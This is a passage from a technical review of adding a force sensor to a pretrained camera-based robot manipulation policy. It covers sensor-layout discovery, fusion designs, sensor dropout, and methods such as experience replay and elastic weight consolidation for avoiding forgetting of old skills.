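Random commands provide variety and help to separate cause from coincidence. In a recording of ordinary work, force readings might rise whenever the room lights come on, because both happen when the shift starts. If the program picks its commands at random, outside events cannot influence the choice, so a link between command and reading that persists over many trials shows that the command affects the reading.

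*Morphology-Agnostic Visual Robotic Control* (2019) uses this idea to find a robot's body in camera images. The method calculates the mutual information between the commands and the motion of each visible point, meaning the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. Points above a threshold count as part of the body. The same calculation could show which of the arm's unlabelled channels respond to the gripper.

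Animal experiments also suggest that self-produced movement matters. *Physical AI* cites a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which one kitten walked around, pulling a second kitten in a basket. Both saw similar scenes, but the first kitten's walking caused the changes in what they saw. Only that kitten developed normal visually guided behaviour.

Brains can also learn to use signals that arrive by an unusual route. *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (von Melchner, Pallas and Sur, 2000) describes ferrets that had surgery soon after birth, which caused nerve fibres from the eye to grow into the hearing pathway on one side of the brain. When a light appeared where only this pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights, not sounds. They could also distinguish striped patterns, though less finely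 than through the normal visual pathway. This suggests that incoming signals partly determine what a brain region does. But the surgery took place while the brain was still developing, so the result is weak evidence that a fully trained policy could make similar use of a new input.

People can learn to interpret a new kind of signal as adults. In *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection* (1969), Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a device that turned a camera picture into vibrations at 400 points on a blind person's back. With training, users learned to recognise objects, and those who moved the camera themselves began to perceive objects in front of them instead of patterns on their skin. Unlike a program that receives unlabelled numbers, the users knew that the signals came from a camera, and instructors could tell them whether their answers were right.

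### Recent work starts with more knowledge

Most methods from 2025 and 2026 assume that engineers know something about the body or the sensor. Those for tracking human movement rely on the skeleton. *Inertial Human Motion Capture* (2026) reviews ways to work out from ordinary movement how motion sensors sit on a person's limbs, given how the limbs connect and the joints bend. *Physical Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns which of a few plausible places on the body each sensor occupies. The main difficulty is distinguishing a sensor slipping from the person moving.

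*Ultra Diffusion Poser* (2026) uses the same type of mapping as Pierce and Kuipers but starts from measured physical distances between sensors on the head, pelvis, wrists and knees. Even with these distances, the layout could be rotated or mirrored, so the system needs a trained network to orient it.

*Representing Data in Robotic Tactile Perception* (2025) describes maps of robot skin sensors that are built by linking touch readings to physical actions and that place sensors from the same body part close together. *A Machine Learning Approach to Contact Localization* (2024) presents a method that learns to predict where a touch occurred without a map of the sensors. The method needs a computer model of the skin's shape and recorded touches at known places, and it was tested only on one touch at a time. In *Robot Body Schema Learning from Full-body Extero/Proprioception Sensors*, Jiang, Zhang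 and Wong (2024) used only a robot's sensor readings to work out how its parts connect, for six simulated robots and one real one.

Other programs try to identify the sensor's type. Inan and Liao trained a network to recognise types such as temperature or humidity from the readings. Its accuracy, averaged over ten runs, ranged from 89.7% to 98.9% across four datasets with 5 to 16 types each. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers kept the version of the network that scored best on the test data. The network also needs labelled examples of every type, so it would mislabel a sensor of a new type. *Sensor Model Identification via Simultaneous Model Selection and State Variable Determination* (2025) instead combines the unknown signal with rough estimates of a robot's position to infer the sensor's type and calibration.

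If the only problem is that channels arrive in the wrong order, the agent may not need to learn their layout. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) builds on a design in which a small network processes each channel separately and an attention mechanism combines the results, so the controller can handle shuffled inputs without retraining. This would help if someone swapped two cables, but it would not teach a camera-trained policy how to use force readings.

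### What statistics cannot supply

The information distance stays the same if each value of a sensor is replaced by its own unique value. It is therefore the same whether readings are in newtons, pounds or an arbitrary code, and reversing their sign does not change it. Average difference depends on scale but cannot reveal what the scale is. Finding the units requires comparing the sensor with a known quantity. For example, hanging a 100-gram weight from a finger should change the measured force by about 1 newton.

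Statistics also cannot show what a reading means for a goal. A sudden rise in force means success when the arm presses a lid shut and failure when a peg hits the rim of a hole. The program can learn that the rise follows a downward movement, but it needs a demonstration, a reward or an instruction to learn which outcome the owner wants.

Danger is harder still to learn from the readings, because a well-run robot rarely encounters it. If the fingers have never pressed with more than 15 newtons, the data contain no sign that 60 would crack a cup or injure a hand. Even 15 newtons may be safe on a wooden peg but harmful to an eye. People therefore have to set the force limits using knowledge from outside the data.

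### The risks of exploring with a robot in service

In Pierce and Kuipers's simulation, the robot could move at random and run into walls without damage. They note that a physical robot would need built-in obstacle avoidance. Olsson and colleagues limited the AIBO's head movement to about five sixths of its range because the neck was the part that broke most often. A robot arm can damage itself, hit people, drop objects or knock over things on the bench.

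Exploration also takes much longer with more motors. The AIBO had two motors with three speeds each, which gives 3² − 1 = 8 possible movements. An arm with seven joints would have 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186. At the AIBO's rate of about 25 seconds of data per movement, trying them all would take 15 hours. The program could test each joint separately if the joints' effects simply added up, but they don't when the arm touches a hard surface, because force can jump within a fraction of a millimetre.

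Moving the arm through empty space is the safest way to explore, but the sensors in the fingers then register little except the fingers' own weight and acceleration. The agent can learn about contact only if the arm touches something. A sensible compromise is to have the arm press slowly on a block of foam, with nobody within reach and a separate controller that stops the arm at a low force.

An agent can explore far less if it starts from what engineers already know. In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model control of a robot arm and a partial model of the arm's body. The body model starts from a hardware description and a recording of one movement, unrelated to the task, that shows how the wrist camera's picture shifts as the arm moves. It returns "unknown" for any relation its evidence does not cover. Learning cannot change the arm's motion limits.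 In 32 trials on four tasks, the system completed 75%, compared with 25% for the same vision-language model in a standard control program. The trials tested the whole system, so they do not show how much the recorded movement contributed.

For the workbench arm, the data sheet should come first, followed by a few small movements to check it. When the gripper closes gently on foam, the force channels along the direction of the grip should change together, and the known weight should produce the expected reading. If either check fails, someone may have swapped a cable or reversed an axis. The owner should fix that before an engineer trains an encoder, a small network that converts the readings into a form the policy can use.

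## Connecting the new sensor to a trained model

Most current robot policies are transformers, networks that handle every input as tokens. A token is a vector of fixed length that might stand for a patch of an image or part of a word. The network mixes tokens through attention, which gives each token i a weighted average of information from all tokens j:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

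The network computes the vectors q, k and v from the tokens, using parameters it learned in training. The vectors q and k each have d entries. The softmax function makes the weights αᵢⱼ positive and scales them to add up to 1. In a camera-only policy, the learned parameters suit images, words and the position of the gripper. An engineer who adds a force sensor has to turn its readings into tokens that the same parameters can work with, and then train the policy to act on them.

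### From readings to tokens

Clark and colleagues' system, MuSe, adds force sensing to a camera-only policy. The camera supplies 5 images a second and each finger sensor supplies 120 readings a second, so each image comes with 24 readings per finger. Each reading contains six numbers, which makes 144 numbers per finger. A small encoder turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the same length as the policy's existing tokens. The encoder's last layer projects into the model's token space. The policy uses the four most recent images, so the two fingers add eight tokens to the 1,024 it already receives. Judging by the sizes of its layers, the encoder has about 0.7 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the main network.

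The new tokens need a suitable scale as well as the right length. *TouchBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can judge physical properties from touch. A model that used an encoder trained from scratch scored 67.4% whether it received the real touch signal, a shuffled one or none, probably because the touch tokens were on average about 67 times as large as the tokens the model normally receives. An engineer can check for this mismatch before training starts.

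The policy also needs a substitute for the force tokens when the sensor is absent, as it is in all the older recordings. MuSe uses a mask token, a single vector that training adjusts like any other parameter. Zeros would be a poor choice because zero newtons is a real measurement, the one a finger gives when it touches nothing. For recordings without force, the training procedure also leaves out the force part of the error.

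Training a policy on some examples that lack a sensor's signal can make it less dependent on that sensor. In *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026), half of each training batch lacked the signal from one fast touch sensor, and the finished policy ran without that sensor. *AT-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that can run with or without touch using the same weights. Without touch, it did about as well as camera-only policies at picking up objects and opening a drawer, though neither task depends much on contact.

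### Early and late fusion

Early fusion feeds the new tokens into the start of the network with the image and word tokens, so every layer can relate them to one another. *Tactile-VLA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compressed a short history of touch readings into one token and added it to the input of a pretrained policy, π₀. The modified policy also outputs a target force, which a controller tries to reach. It unplugged and reinserted a charger in 90% of attempts, compared with 40% for π₀ without touch. With a USB plug, the rates were 35% and 5%.

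The same policy learned the words "softly" and "hard" only from demonstrations with the USB plug. When it later handled the charger, it pressed with 4.7 newtons for "softly" and 9.1 for "hard". This is the best argument for early fusion, because it shows that the policy can connect touch with what it has already learned about language. But only the touch policy had force targets and a controller to reach them, so its higher success rates may come as much from its outputs as from its new input.

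Late fusion leaves the original input alone and brings in force further inside the network, through small added layers known as adapters. In MuSe's adapters, the network's internal state h attends to the force tokens F, and a gate g controls how much of the result u is added:

h′ = h + g · u(h, F)

The gate g is a single number that starts at 0, so the policy initially behaves exactly as it did before. The gate can still learn, because the slope of the training error with respect to g depends on u, which is usually not zero. Once g moves away from 0, the adapter's other parameters begin to learn too. Adding extra tokens at the start of the network doesn't preserve the original behavior in this way, because they immediately take some attention away from the existing tokens.

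The survey *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Xiang, Wang and Yuan, 2027) describes a field divided over how to add touch to a pretrained network. One group reshapes the network to accept touch as an equal input. The other keeps touch in separate modules because it regards the network's existing knowledge as fragile. The survey cites a systematic comparison in which torque signals worked best in the part of the policy that generates movements, rather than the part that handles images and language.

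A test in *SimpleTouch* also supports some separation. The researchers trained the Tactile-VLA design on six simulated tasks, where it averaged 41.8%. This was slightly below the 46.3% averaged by π₀.₅, a newer policy in the π₀ family, which had no touch input. Tactile-VLA was better at inserting a tube (56% against 34%) but much worse at lifting a can (15% against 59%). *SimpleTouch* presents a rival design, so its test is weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

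### A frozen touch encoder with its own expert

That rival design keeps touch separate until the policy chooses a movement. It uses camera-based gel sensors and a pretrained encoder named T3, which turns each picture of the gel into 197 tokens, one summarising the whole picture and one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. A second network, the touch expert, processes these tokens, and the part of π₀.₅ that generates movements uses its results at every layer. During training, the touch expert also learns to predict T3's output at ten later moments. The deployed robot doesn't make these predictions, so they don't slow it down.

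With 50 demonstrations per task, this policy averaged 77.5% success on the six simulated tasks. On four tasks with a real robot, it averaged 71.3%, compared with 37.5% for π₀.₅ without touch. In further tests on four of the simulated tasks, success rose from 39.0% without touch to 57.5% with only the summary token and 74.3% with all 197 tokens. It fell to 70.5% when training also changed the encoder, probably because 50 demonstrations are too few to improve on what T3 had learned from much more data. Without the prediction of future touch, success was 68.8%.

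In *TacInno*, a second group (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main comparison on the same six tasks and measured 76.8% for SimpleTouch and 47.5% for π₀.₅ without touch. These averages are close to the first group's, but the results for single tasks are not. For π₀.₅, the first group reported 26% at inserting an object into a hole and 92% at lifting a bottle, while the second reported 88% and 26%. The general finding that touch helps therefore looks sound, but a score on one task is weak evidence of which design is better.

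This design freezes only the touch encoder. The rest of the policy, including the part that handles images and language, is trained on demonstrations of a single task, with nothing to protect its older skills. The workbench arm also can't use the touch encoder directly, because the encoder was made for pictures of gel and the arm's sensors produce six numbers each. A small encoder trained from scratch is enough for the arm.

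### Drawing touch onto the camera image

An engineer can avoid adding new inputs by drawing the touch signal on the pictures that the policy already receives. *TAP-VLA* (Van der Merwe, Shehab and colleagues, 2026) does this with gel sensors that have markers printed on them. Software tracks how far the markers have moved since the gripper closed, which removes most of the effect of the grip and leaves the effects of weight and outside contact. It averages these movements over a coarse grid, works out where each grid point would appear in each camera's picture, and draws a coloured line there. Each line's length and colour show how strongly the gel is being dragged sideways.

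The team trained π₀.₅ on these pictures with 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks. In one task, the policy had to sort opaque medicine bottles that weighed 38 grams empty and 422 grams full. It put 24 of 30 in the correct container, while three alternatives did no better than guessing. One alternative had no touch input, one received the raw touch pictures as extra camera views, and one had a new encoder. Across all four tasks, the policy with drawn lines succeeded in 94 of 120 attempts, and each alternative succeeded in fewer than half.

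These alternatives were fairly weak. The new encoder was a small network trained from scratch, and SimpleTouch's results suggest that a pretrained one would have done much better. Still, all the touch policies received the same signal, so how it reached the network clearly mattered.

The method needs calibrated cameras, and the lines it draws can hide part of the scene. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that it could work for any signal that software can draw, including force and torque, but they tested only gel sensors. For the workbench arm, an arrow at each fingertip could show the direction and size of the force. Torque would be harder to show clearly. The policy would also receive force readings only as often as it receives pictures, which is far less often than the sensor takes them.

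An image is also not always the best input format for a pretrained model. In *TouchBench*, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-9B answered 69.7% of one set of touch questions correctly when given a text summary of the signal, 65.7% when given the raw values as text and only 56.4% when given an image of the signal. The test involved answering questions, not moving a robot, but it suggests trying more than one format before collecting hundreds of demonstrations.

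### Language as the common link

Words can also help during training, even when the sensor has its own encoder. Jones, Mees and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sight*, call their method FuSe. They took Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, and added encoders for touch and sound. They then trained it on 26,866 recordings with descriptions such as "the object feels squishy". The total training error has three parts:

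L = L_BC + β L_gen + λ L_contrast

L_BC is the usual error in imitating the demonstrator. L_gen measures how well the network can produce the description from the sensor recordings. L_contrast is low when the network's internal summary of a recording is close to that of its own description and far from those of other recordings. Jones and colleagues set both weights to 1. The added terms train the network to use touch, because a camera often cannot show whether an object is squishy.

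The method raised success rates by more than 20% over every alternative tested. Its advantage over a camera-only version was greatest when the robot had to find objects inside a paper shopping bag, where the cameras see little. When objects looked alike, adding a description of how the target felt to the instructions raised the share of attempts in which the gripper reached the right object from 37% to 53%. Successful grasps rose only from 34% to 37%, so the descriptions helped much more with choosing an object than with handling it.

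An engineer could label the arm's force recordings with phrases such as "the peg has jammed against the left rim". But such phrases don't give the size of the force, and writing them takes work. FuSe also used about 60 times as many recordings as MuSe did to introduce force.

### MuSe: adding force without losing the old tasks

The experiments described so far measured success on tasks from the new training data but did not check whether the policies could still do what they did before. Clark and colleagues tested both. They started with a model that predicts future camera images as well as movements, and trained it on 1,271 recorded episodes of 21 tasks, including erasing a whiteboard, inserting pegs and putting food in bowls. The gripper's fingers already had force sensors during these recordings, but the researchers did not give the model the readings.

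They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a mixture of those episodes and 434 new ones that included force. The new episodes covered five tasks, such as erasing drawings from a curved vase and putting a peg into a ridged hole that tends to jam. This practice of mixing in old recordings is experience replay. Force entered through both early and late fusion. The training error combined three predictions:

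L = λₐ L_act + λₒ L_obs + λ_f L_force

L_act measures the error in predicting the arm's next movements, L_obs the error in predicting future camera images, and L_force the error in predicting future force readings. Predicting images matters because both the old and new recordings contain them. The network can learn from the new episodes how a scene looks when force rises, and then recognise similar scenes in the old ones.

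When running, the policy predicts movements and forces 0.8 seconds ahead. A controller uses the predicted forces to keep the arm stiff in free space and let it yield on contact. Each trial ended if the measured force exceeded 20 newtons or the torque exceeded 6 newton-metres. The table shows the results on the new tasks. Partial success at wiping or at picking and placing earned half a point.

| New task | MuSe | MuSe with fixed stiffness | Trained without force | Trained without the first stage |
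|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a vase | 11.5/15 | 8/15 | 5/15 | 8/15 |
| Inserting a peg | 13/15 | 11/15 | 9/15 | 6/15 |
| Picking and placing | 7.5/10 | – | 7.5/10 | 5/10 |

Force sensing helped on tasks where contact was difficult and made no difference to picking and placing. Much of the benefit came from letting the controller vary its stiffness. With fixed stiffness, the policy still received force readings but lost 3.5 of the 6.5 points that force sensing had added on the vase task, and 2 of the 4 on the peg task. An engineer who connects the sensor to the network but leaves the controller unchanged should expect a smaller improvement.

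The old tasks used objects and peg shapes that did not appear in the new episodes.

| Old task | MuSe | Original camera-only policy | MuSe without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | 12.5/15 | 8.5/15 | 0.5/15 |
| Inserting other pegs | 10/15 | 8/15 | 2/15 |
| Picking and placing | 6.5/10 | 5.5/10 | 5.5/10 |

Without replay, the policy almost completely lost two of the three old skills. It tried to twist rectangular pegs into their holes, a movement that had worked for the round pegs in the new data. With replay, it did better than the original policy on every old task. Each task had only 10 to 15 trials, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

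The improvement on old tasks could have more than one cause. MuSe had force readings and a controller that yields at contact, but it had also been trained on wiping a vase, which is similar to wiping a whiteboard. Clark and colleagues did not report old-task results for a policy trained with the new episodes and replay but without force readings. The results therefore show that a policy can gain a sensor without losing its old skills, but not how much the sensor improved those skills.

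The researchers checked what the network had learned about force by comparing its predictions on the old tasks with the withheld sensor readings.

| Version | Average error in predicted force and torque |
|---|---|
| Complete MuSe | 8.4 |
| Without predicting future images | 9.9 |
| Force merged with other inputs in one linear layer | 11.5 |
| Force added to the existing tokens | 11.8 |
| Late fusion only | 12.1 |
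| Without replay | 12.4 |

A standard alternative, Diffusion Policy, had the same data and replay but did not predict images. Its error was 6.0 on the new tasks and 18.3 on the old ones, so it had learned the forces of the tasks it practised but little about contact in general. Even MuSe's average error of around 8 is large beside a 20-newton safety limit. The error combines newtons with newton-metres, but most of it is probably force, because torques at a fingertip are usually numerically small. Such predictions can help set the arm's stiffness, but they are too rough to protect a person's hand.

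MuSe is the closest published match to the workbench arm, but it leaves several gaps. Clark and colleagues added one type of sensor to one policy and tested it on a few tabletop tasks. They had all the original training data for replay, which the owner of a purchased arm may not have. The training ran offline on eight graphics processors, so the policy did not learn while in use. The sensors were on the fingers from the beginning, so the camera always saw the same gripper, whereas fitting new sensors to an existing arm may change the shape of its fingers and what its wrist camera sees.

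### Policies that ignore the new sensor

A policy may not use the new sensor's readings even when the connection is well designed. Jones and colleagues found that fine-tuned policies tend to rely on their original inputs, and Xiang and colleagues report the same when researchers simply attach touch readings to the other inputs. One reason is that contact is brief. Suppose the arm's fingers are in contact for 5% of its recorded moments, and force readings would halve the error in those moments. If the error without force readings is the same at every moment, using them lowers the average training error by only 2.5%. The actual reduction may be even smaller, because movements during contact are usually tiny.

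Another reason is that touch often repeats what the policy already knows. When a gripper closes on a foam block, the camera image and the command are enough to predict most of the rise in force. In *TacInno*, Li and colleagues separate the change in touch, ΔX, into two parts:

ΔX = E[ΔX | current touch, images, movements] + ν

Future touch readings can be split into two parts. A perfect predictor could work out the first part from the current touch reading, the camera images and the movements. Only later touch readings can show the remainder, ν, such as a cup starting to slip before the slip is visible. If a policy is trained to predict all future touch, most of its training will go toward predicting the first part.

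To fix this, they train one network to compress each short stretch of touch readings into a 16-bit code, and another to reconstruct the readings from the code. Both networks also receive the images and movements, so the code only has to carry what they leave out. The robot's policy then learns to predict the code from its current inputs, which pushes it to detect early signs such as a rising sideways force. The policy averaged 87.5% on the six simulated tasks, about 11 points above SimpleTouch. When the code instead described the whole change in touch, success on the two lifting tasks fell by 21 points.

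A score can also rise after a sensor is added for reasons unrelated to the sensor. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of adding a wrist force sensor to π₀.₅, with 40 attempts at each of five tasks. The policy averaged 39.0% without force, and two existing designs with force averaged 40.5% and 37.5%. The team then changed only how the camera-only policy was trained. This type of policy refines random numbers into a movement over several steps, and the team trained it more on the last steps, where small corrections happen. That raised the average to 56.0%.

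Their own method of adding force raised it to 66.0%. The current force reading adjusts how strongly each layer responds, the previous two seconds of readings enter as tokens, and the force encoder learns only from moments of contact. Key insertion, where the camera cannot see into the lock, rose from 37.5% to 60.0%, but inserting a USB plug stayed at 47.5%. Of the 27 points the complete method gained, 17 came from training that involved no force data. A fair test of a new sensor therefore needs a comparison with a camera-only policy that has the same training improvements.

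### Policies that rely on it too much

The opposite failure occurs when a sensor breaks or its signal drops out. *FELT* (2026) reports trials in which a policy trained with real touch data received only zeros instead. The table compares these trials with those of the same policy receiving real touch data and a separate policy trained on cameras alone, using 20 attempts per task.

| Task | Real touch | Touch replaced by zeros | Trained on cameras alone |
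|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a tube | 55% | 20% | 40% |
| Nesting cups | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| Wiping with an eraser | 90% | 50% | 65% |
| Inserting a triangular peg | 70% | 55% | 50% |

On three of the four tasks, the robot performed worse after losing touch input than if it had never had the sensor. Adding a force sensor may therefore improve an arm's usual performance but leave it performing worse than before if a cable comes loose.

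Reliance on the camera can be just as harmful. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot that used cameras, instructions and the electric currents in its motors, which indicate contact. The robot completed 14 of 30 attempts under normal conditions, but only 2 when all camera images were missing a random 10% of the times it planned its next movements.

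Their method measures what share of the attention weights falls on each kind of input. During most of training, it blanks out the dominant input in up to 60% of examples and rewards the network for spreading its attention more evenly. The trained policy completed 15 of 30 attempts with camera dropouts and 15 of 30 without them, but it failed all five attempts to close a zipper, while the ordinary policy succeeded three times. A policy trained with inputs blanked out at random completed only 4 of 30 attempts, even when every camera worked. That policy was also trained without the reward for even attention, so the comparison doesn't show whether that reward mattered more than targeting the dominant input.

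A less drastic approach is to use touch data only during contact. The policy in *OmniVTA* (2026) predicts how likely contact is and weights touch accordingly, keeping the weight near zero while the gripper moves freely. This protection depends on accurate predictions, and the policy's performance fell as they got worse. On the workbench arm, a sensor stuck at 10 newtons could look like permanent contact and keep the weight high even when the gripper is touching nothing.

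### Revealing both failures

Switching off the new sensor when testing a trained policy can reveal whether the policy ignores the sensor or depends on it too much. Li and colleagues did this with touch and found that some existing policies performed almost as well as before, which means they had made little use of it. Their own policy's success rate at lifting a can fell from 88% to 0%. This is evidence that the policy uses touch, as they say, but it also means that the robot cannot do the task if the sensor fails.

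A large drop can also occur because the policy always received live readings in training and behaves oddly when it gets a row of zeros, even if it learned nothing useful from touch. *PredTac* (2026) describes a more careful test in simulation, which keeps the policy's weights fixed and replaces the current touch signal with one from another attempt, so the values look normal but do not match what is happening. The replacement comes either from any other attempt or from one in which contact began and ended at similar times. If the policy does badly with the first kind of replacement but well with the time-matched kind, it is probably using touch to tell when contact occurs, rather than how hard or in which direction the gripper is pressing.

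For the workbench arm, the most informative comparison would keep the pegs and starting positions the same and vary only the force input: real readings, the mask token, readings from another attempt, and readings with one sensor stuck at 10 newtons. With the mask token, the arm should perform about as well as it did under the old camera-only policy. If using readings from another attempt doesn't change the results, the new sensor contributes nothing to the policy.

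The stuck sensor is the dangerous case, because a false reading could make the arm press harder or change its stiffness at the wrong moment. These trials need the same precautions as the arm's first presses on foam, plus an emergency stop that does not depend on the finger sensors under test. Motor currents, which Shikada and colleagues used to detect contact, could supply the signal for that stop.

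## Keeping old skills while learning the new sensor

Training the arm on force recordings changes many of the parameters it also uses to pick up cups. When Clark and colleagues left the old recordings out of MuSe's training, for example, the policy almost completely lost its ability to wipe a whiteboard. To prevent this, engineers can mix old recordings into the new training, penalise changes to the parameters old skills depend on, or add separate parameters for the new sensor.

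### Why new training overwrites old skills

Training changes the parameters θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on the current data fastest:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

∇L_new is the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the new error responds to each parameter. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, one step changes the error on the old tasks by

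ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

A training step on the new sensor's data also improves the old tasks if its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient for those tasks, and makes them worse if the two point in opposite directions.

A policy that has finished learning its old tasks is near the minimum of its old error, where ∇L_old is almost zero, so the first few training steps on the new sensor do little harm. After that, the harm grows roughly with the square of the distance the parameters move. It also depends on the direction they move, because some parameters can change a lot without affecting performance on the old tasks, while small changes to others ruin it.

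New data can also teach a policy behavior that conflicts with an old skill. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on both one-armed and two-armed robot tasks. Its two-armed skills got much worse when it later learned one-armed tasks. They attribute this to the second arm doing nothing in the one-armed recordings, which teaches the policy to suppress that arm's movements. Similarly, a policy whose new data contains only firm contact could unlearn cautious habits such as a light grip.

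### Measuring what the policy has lost

Suppose the arm succeeds in 90% of attempts at a task just after learning it. Its success rate on that task falls to 80% after it learns a second task and to 70% after a third. The losses are 10 and 20 points, so the average loss is 15 points. Researchers call this average negative backward transfer, or NBT. For task k in a sequence of K tasks, it is

NBT_k = (1 / (K − k)) Σ_τ (c_{k,k} − c_{k,τ}), summed over τ = k+1, …, K

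where c_{k,τ} is the success rate on task k after training on task τ. The value for a whole sequence is the average over its tasks. Papers often give it as a fraction, so 15 points becomes 0.15. A negative value means that later learning improved the old tasks.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, a policy that reaches 40% success on a task can lose at most 40 points, while one that reaches 90% can lose 90. Dividing each loss by the starting success rate corrects this. Second, a policy can score well because it never learned much. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the policy π₀ from random parameters and another from its pretrained ones. Their NBT values were almost the same, −0.039 and −0.032, but the copy without pretraining reached an average success rate of only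 65.5%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained one.

### Replaying old recordings

Zhu and colleagues used experience replay on physical robots. They taught the policy π₀.₅ five one-armed tasks in sequence, including hanging a cup on a rack and folding a towel, with 500 demonstrations of each. After each task, they saved randomly chosen demonstrations in a buffer that held 100, or 20% of the number used to teach one task. The tasks learned so far shared the buffer equally, so each had 100 demonstrations in it after the first task, 50 after the second and 25 after the fourth.

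At every later training step, the computer drew its examples from the buffer with 20% probability and from the new task otherwise. Training on each later task took 5,000 steps instead of 4,000, so the new task got as much practice as it would have without replay. The table shows average scores out of 100 at the end of the sequence, with partial credit for completing some of a task's stages. The researchers ran a similar sequence of five two-armed tasks.

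| Training method | One-armed tasks | Two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One task after another, no replay | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |

Replay did better than joint training, which trains on all the tasks together, for the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between tasks that the network learns at the same time. On the one-armed tasks, however, most of the gap came from pressing a button, where joint training scored 33.3. On the other four tasks, joint training averaged 94.9, close to replay's 96.5.

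A small buffer was enough, provided that training used it often. With a buffer of 2% instead of 20%, performance on old tasks still improved by 0.25 points on average, even though the buffer held only two demonstrations of each old task by the time the fifth task arrived. With 0.2%, performance on old tasks fell by 9 points. It fell by 21 points when training drew from the 20% buffer in only 5% of steps. Drawing from that buffer in half the steps improved performance on old tasks by almost 9 points but made new tasks harder to learn.

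The best mixture also depends on which skills are most easily lost. For a sequence of ten tasks that alternated between one arm and two, the team raised the replay share to 30% and replayed two-armed demonstrations twice as often as one-armed ones. With this mixture, the average loss on old tasks was 2.7 points.

Random sampling can miss the moments that matter most. For example, a peg may touch the rim of a hole for a few tenths of a second in a much longer demonstration. *PHASER* (2026) describes a method that gives every phase of a movement equal space in the buffer and more often replays the phases most at risk of being forgotten. The method seems well suited to force data. In simulation, it raised average success by up to 31% over ordinary replay with the same amount of storage.

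A policy can also lose a skill because the scale of its outputs has changed. The network outputs numbers in a standard range, and software converts them into real movements using statistics from the training data. If an engineer recalculates those statistics for each new task, the same output produces a different movement. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's scale throughout. Setting the force sensor's scale from its rated range would be safer than using the first week of recordings, which may contain only light contact.

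### Penalising changes to important parameters

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects old skills without replaying old data. EWC estimates how much each parameter matters to the old tasks and makes the important ones harder to change.

Let θ* be the parameters at the end of the old training. Close to θ*, a quadratic function approximates the old error:

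L_old(θ) ≈ L_old(θ*) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)(θⱼ − θ*ⱼ)

There is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the old error curves. For a network with 479 million parameters, H would have more than 200 quadrillion entries. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, one number per parameter, and estimates it with a quantity called Fisher information:

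Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(a | x, θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²]

Here p(a | x, θ*) is the probability that the old policy assigns to action a when it receives input x, and E is the average over the old data. Fᵢ is large if a small change to parameter i would greatly alter what the policy does. Adding the resulting penalty to the new task's error gives the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

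L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θ*ᵢ is its old value, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, both 0 after the old training, with F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. The new task's error is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², which is zero when the parameters add up to 2. Training without the penalty moves both parameters to 1, which raises the old error by about 5. With the penalty and λ = 1, θ₁ moves to 0.02 and θ₂ to 1.89. The old error rises by 0.18, and the new error is about 0.01.

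In real networks, the quadratic approximation holds only near θ*, but learning a new task may require moving the parameters far from it. EWC also keeps only the diagonal of H, so it ignores the harm that individually harmless changes can do in combination.

### How well pretrained policies remember

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. They trained two pretrained policies, π₀ and GR00T N1.5 (about 3 billion parameters each), on ten tasks in sequence. In the replay runs, they stored 1,000 recorded moments per task, or about 20% of the data, and drew half of each training batch from old tasks. The table shows NBT for LIBERO-Object, where the robot puts different groceries into a basket, and for LIBERO-10, whose tasks and scenes vary much more.

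| Policy and test suite | No protection | EWC | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO-Object | 0.696 | 0.608 | −0.007 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.562 | 0.543 | −0.070 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-Object | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.004 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.082 |

EWC barely reduced forgetting, and on LIBERO-Object it lowered GR00T's success rate on newly learned tasks from 96.4% to 82.6%. Replay almost eliminated forgetting and left that rate nearly unchanged.

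Pretrained policies also needed less old data than small policies trained from scratch. With a 2% buffer, or 100 recorded moments per task, the pretrained policies had an average NBT of about 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the small ones. These averages leave out LIBERO-10, where GR00T's NBT was 0.525 with the same buffer. With a 0.2% buffer, every policy forgot most of what it had learned. Larger size also seems to help. Among versions of π₀ trained from scratch, the smallest had an NBT of 0.11 and the largest −0.05.

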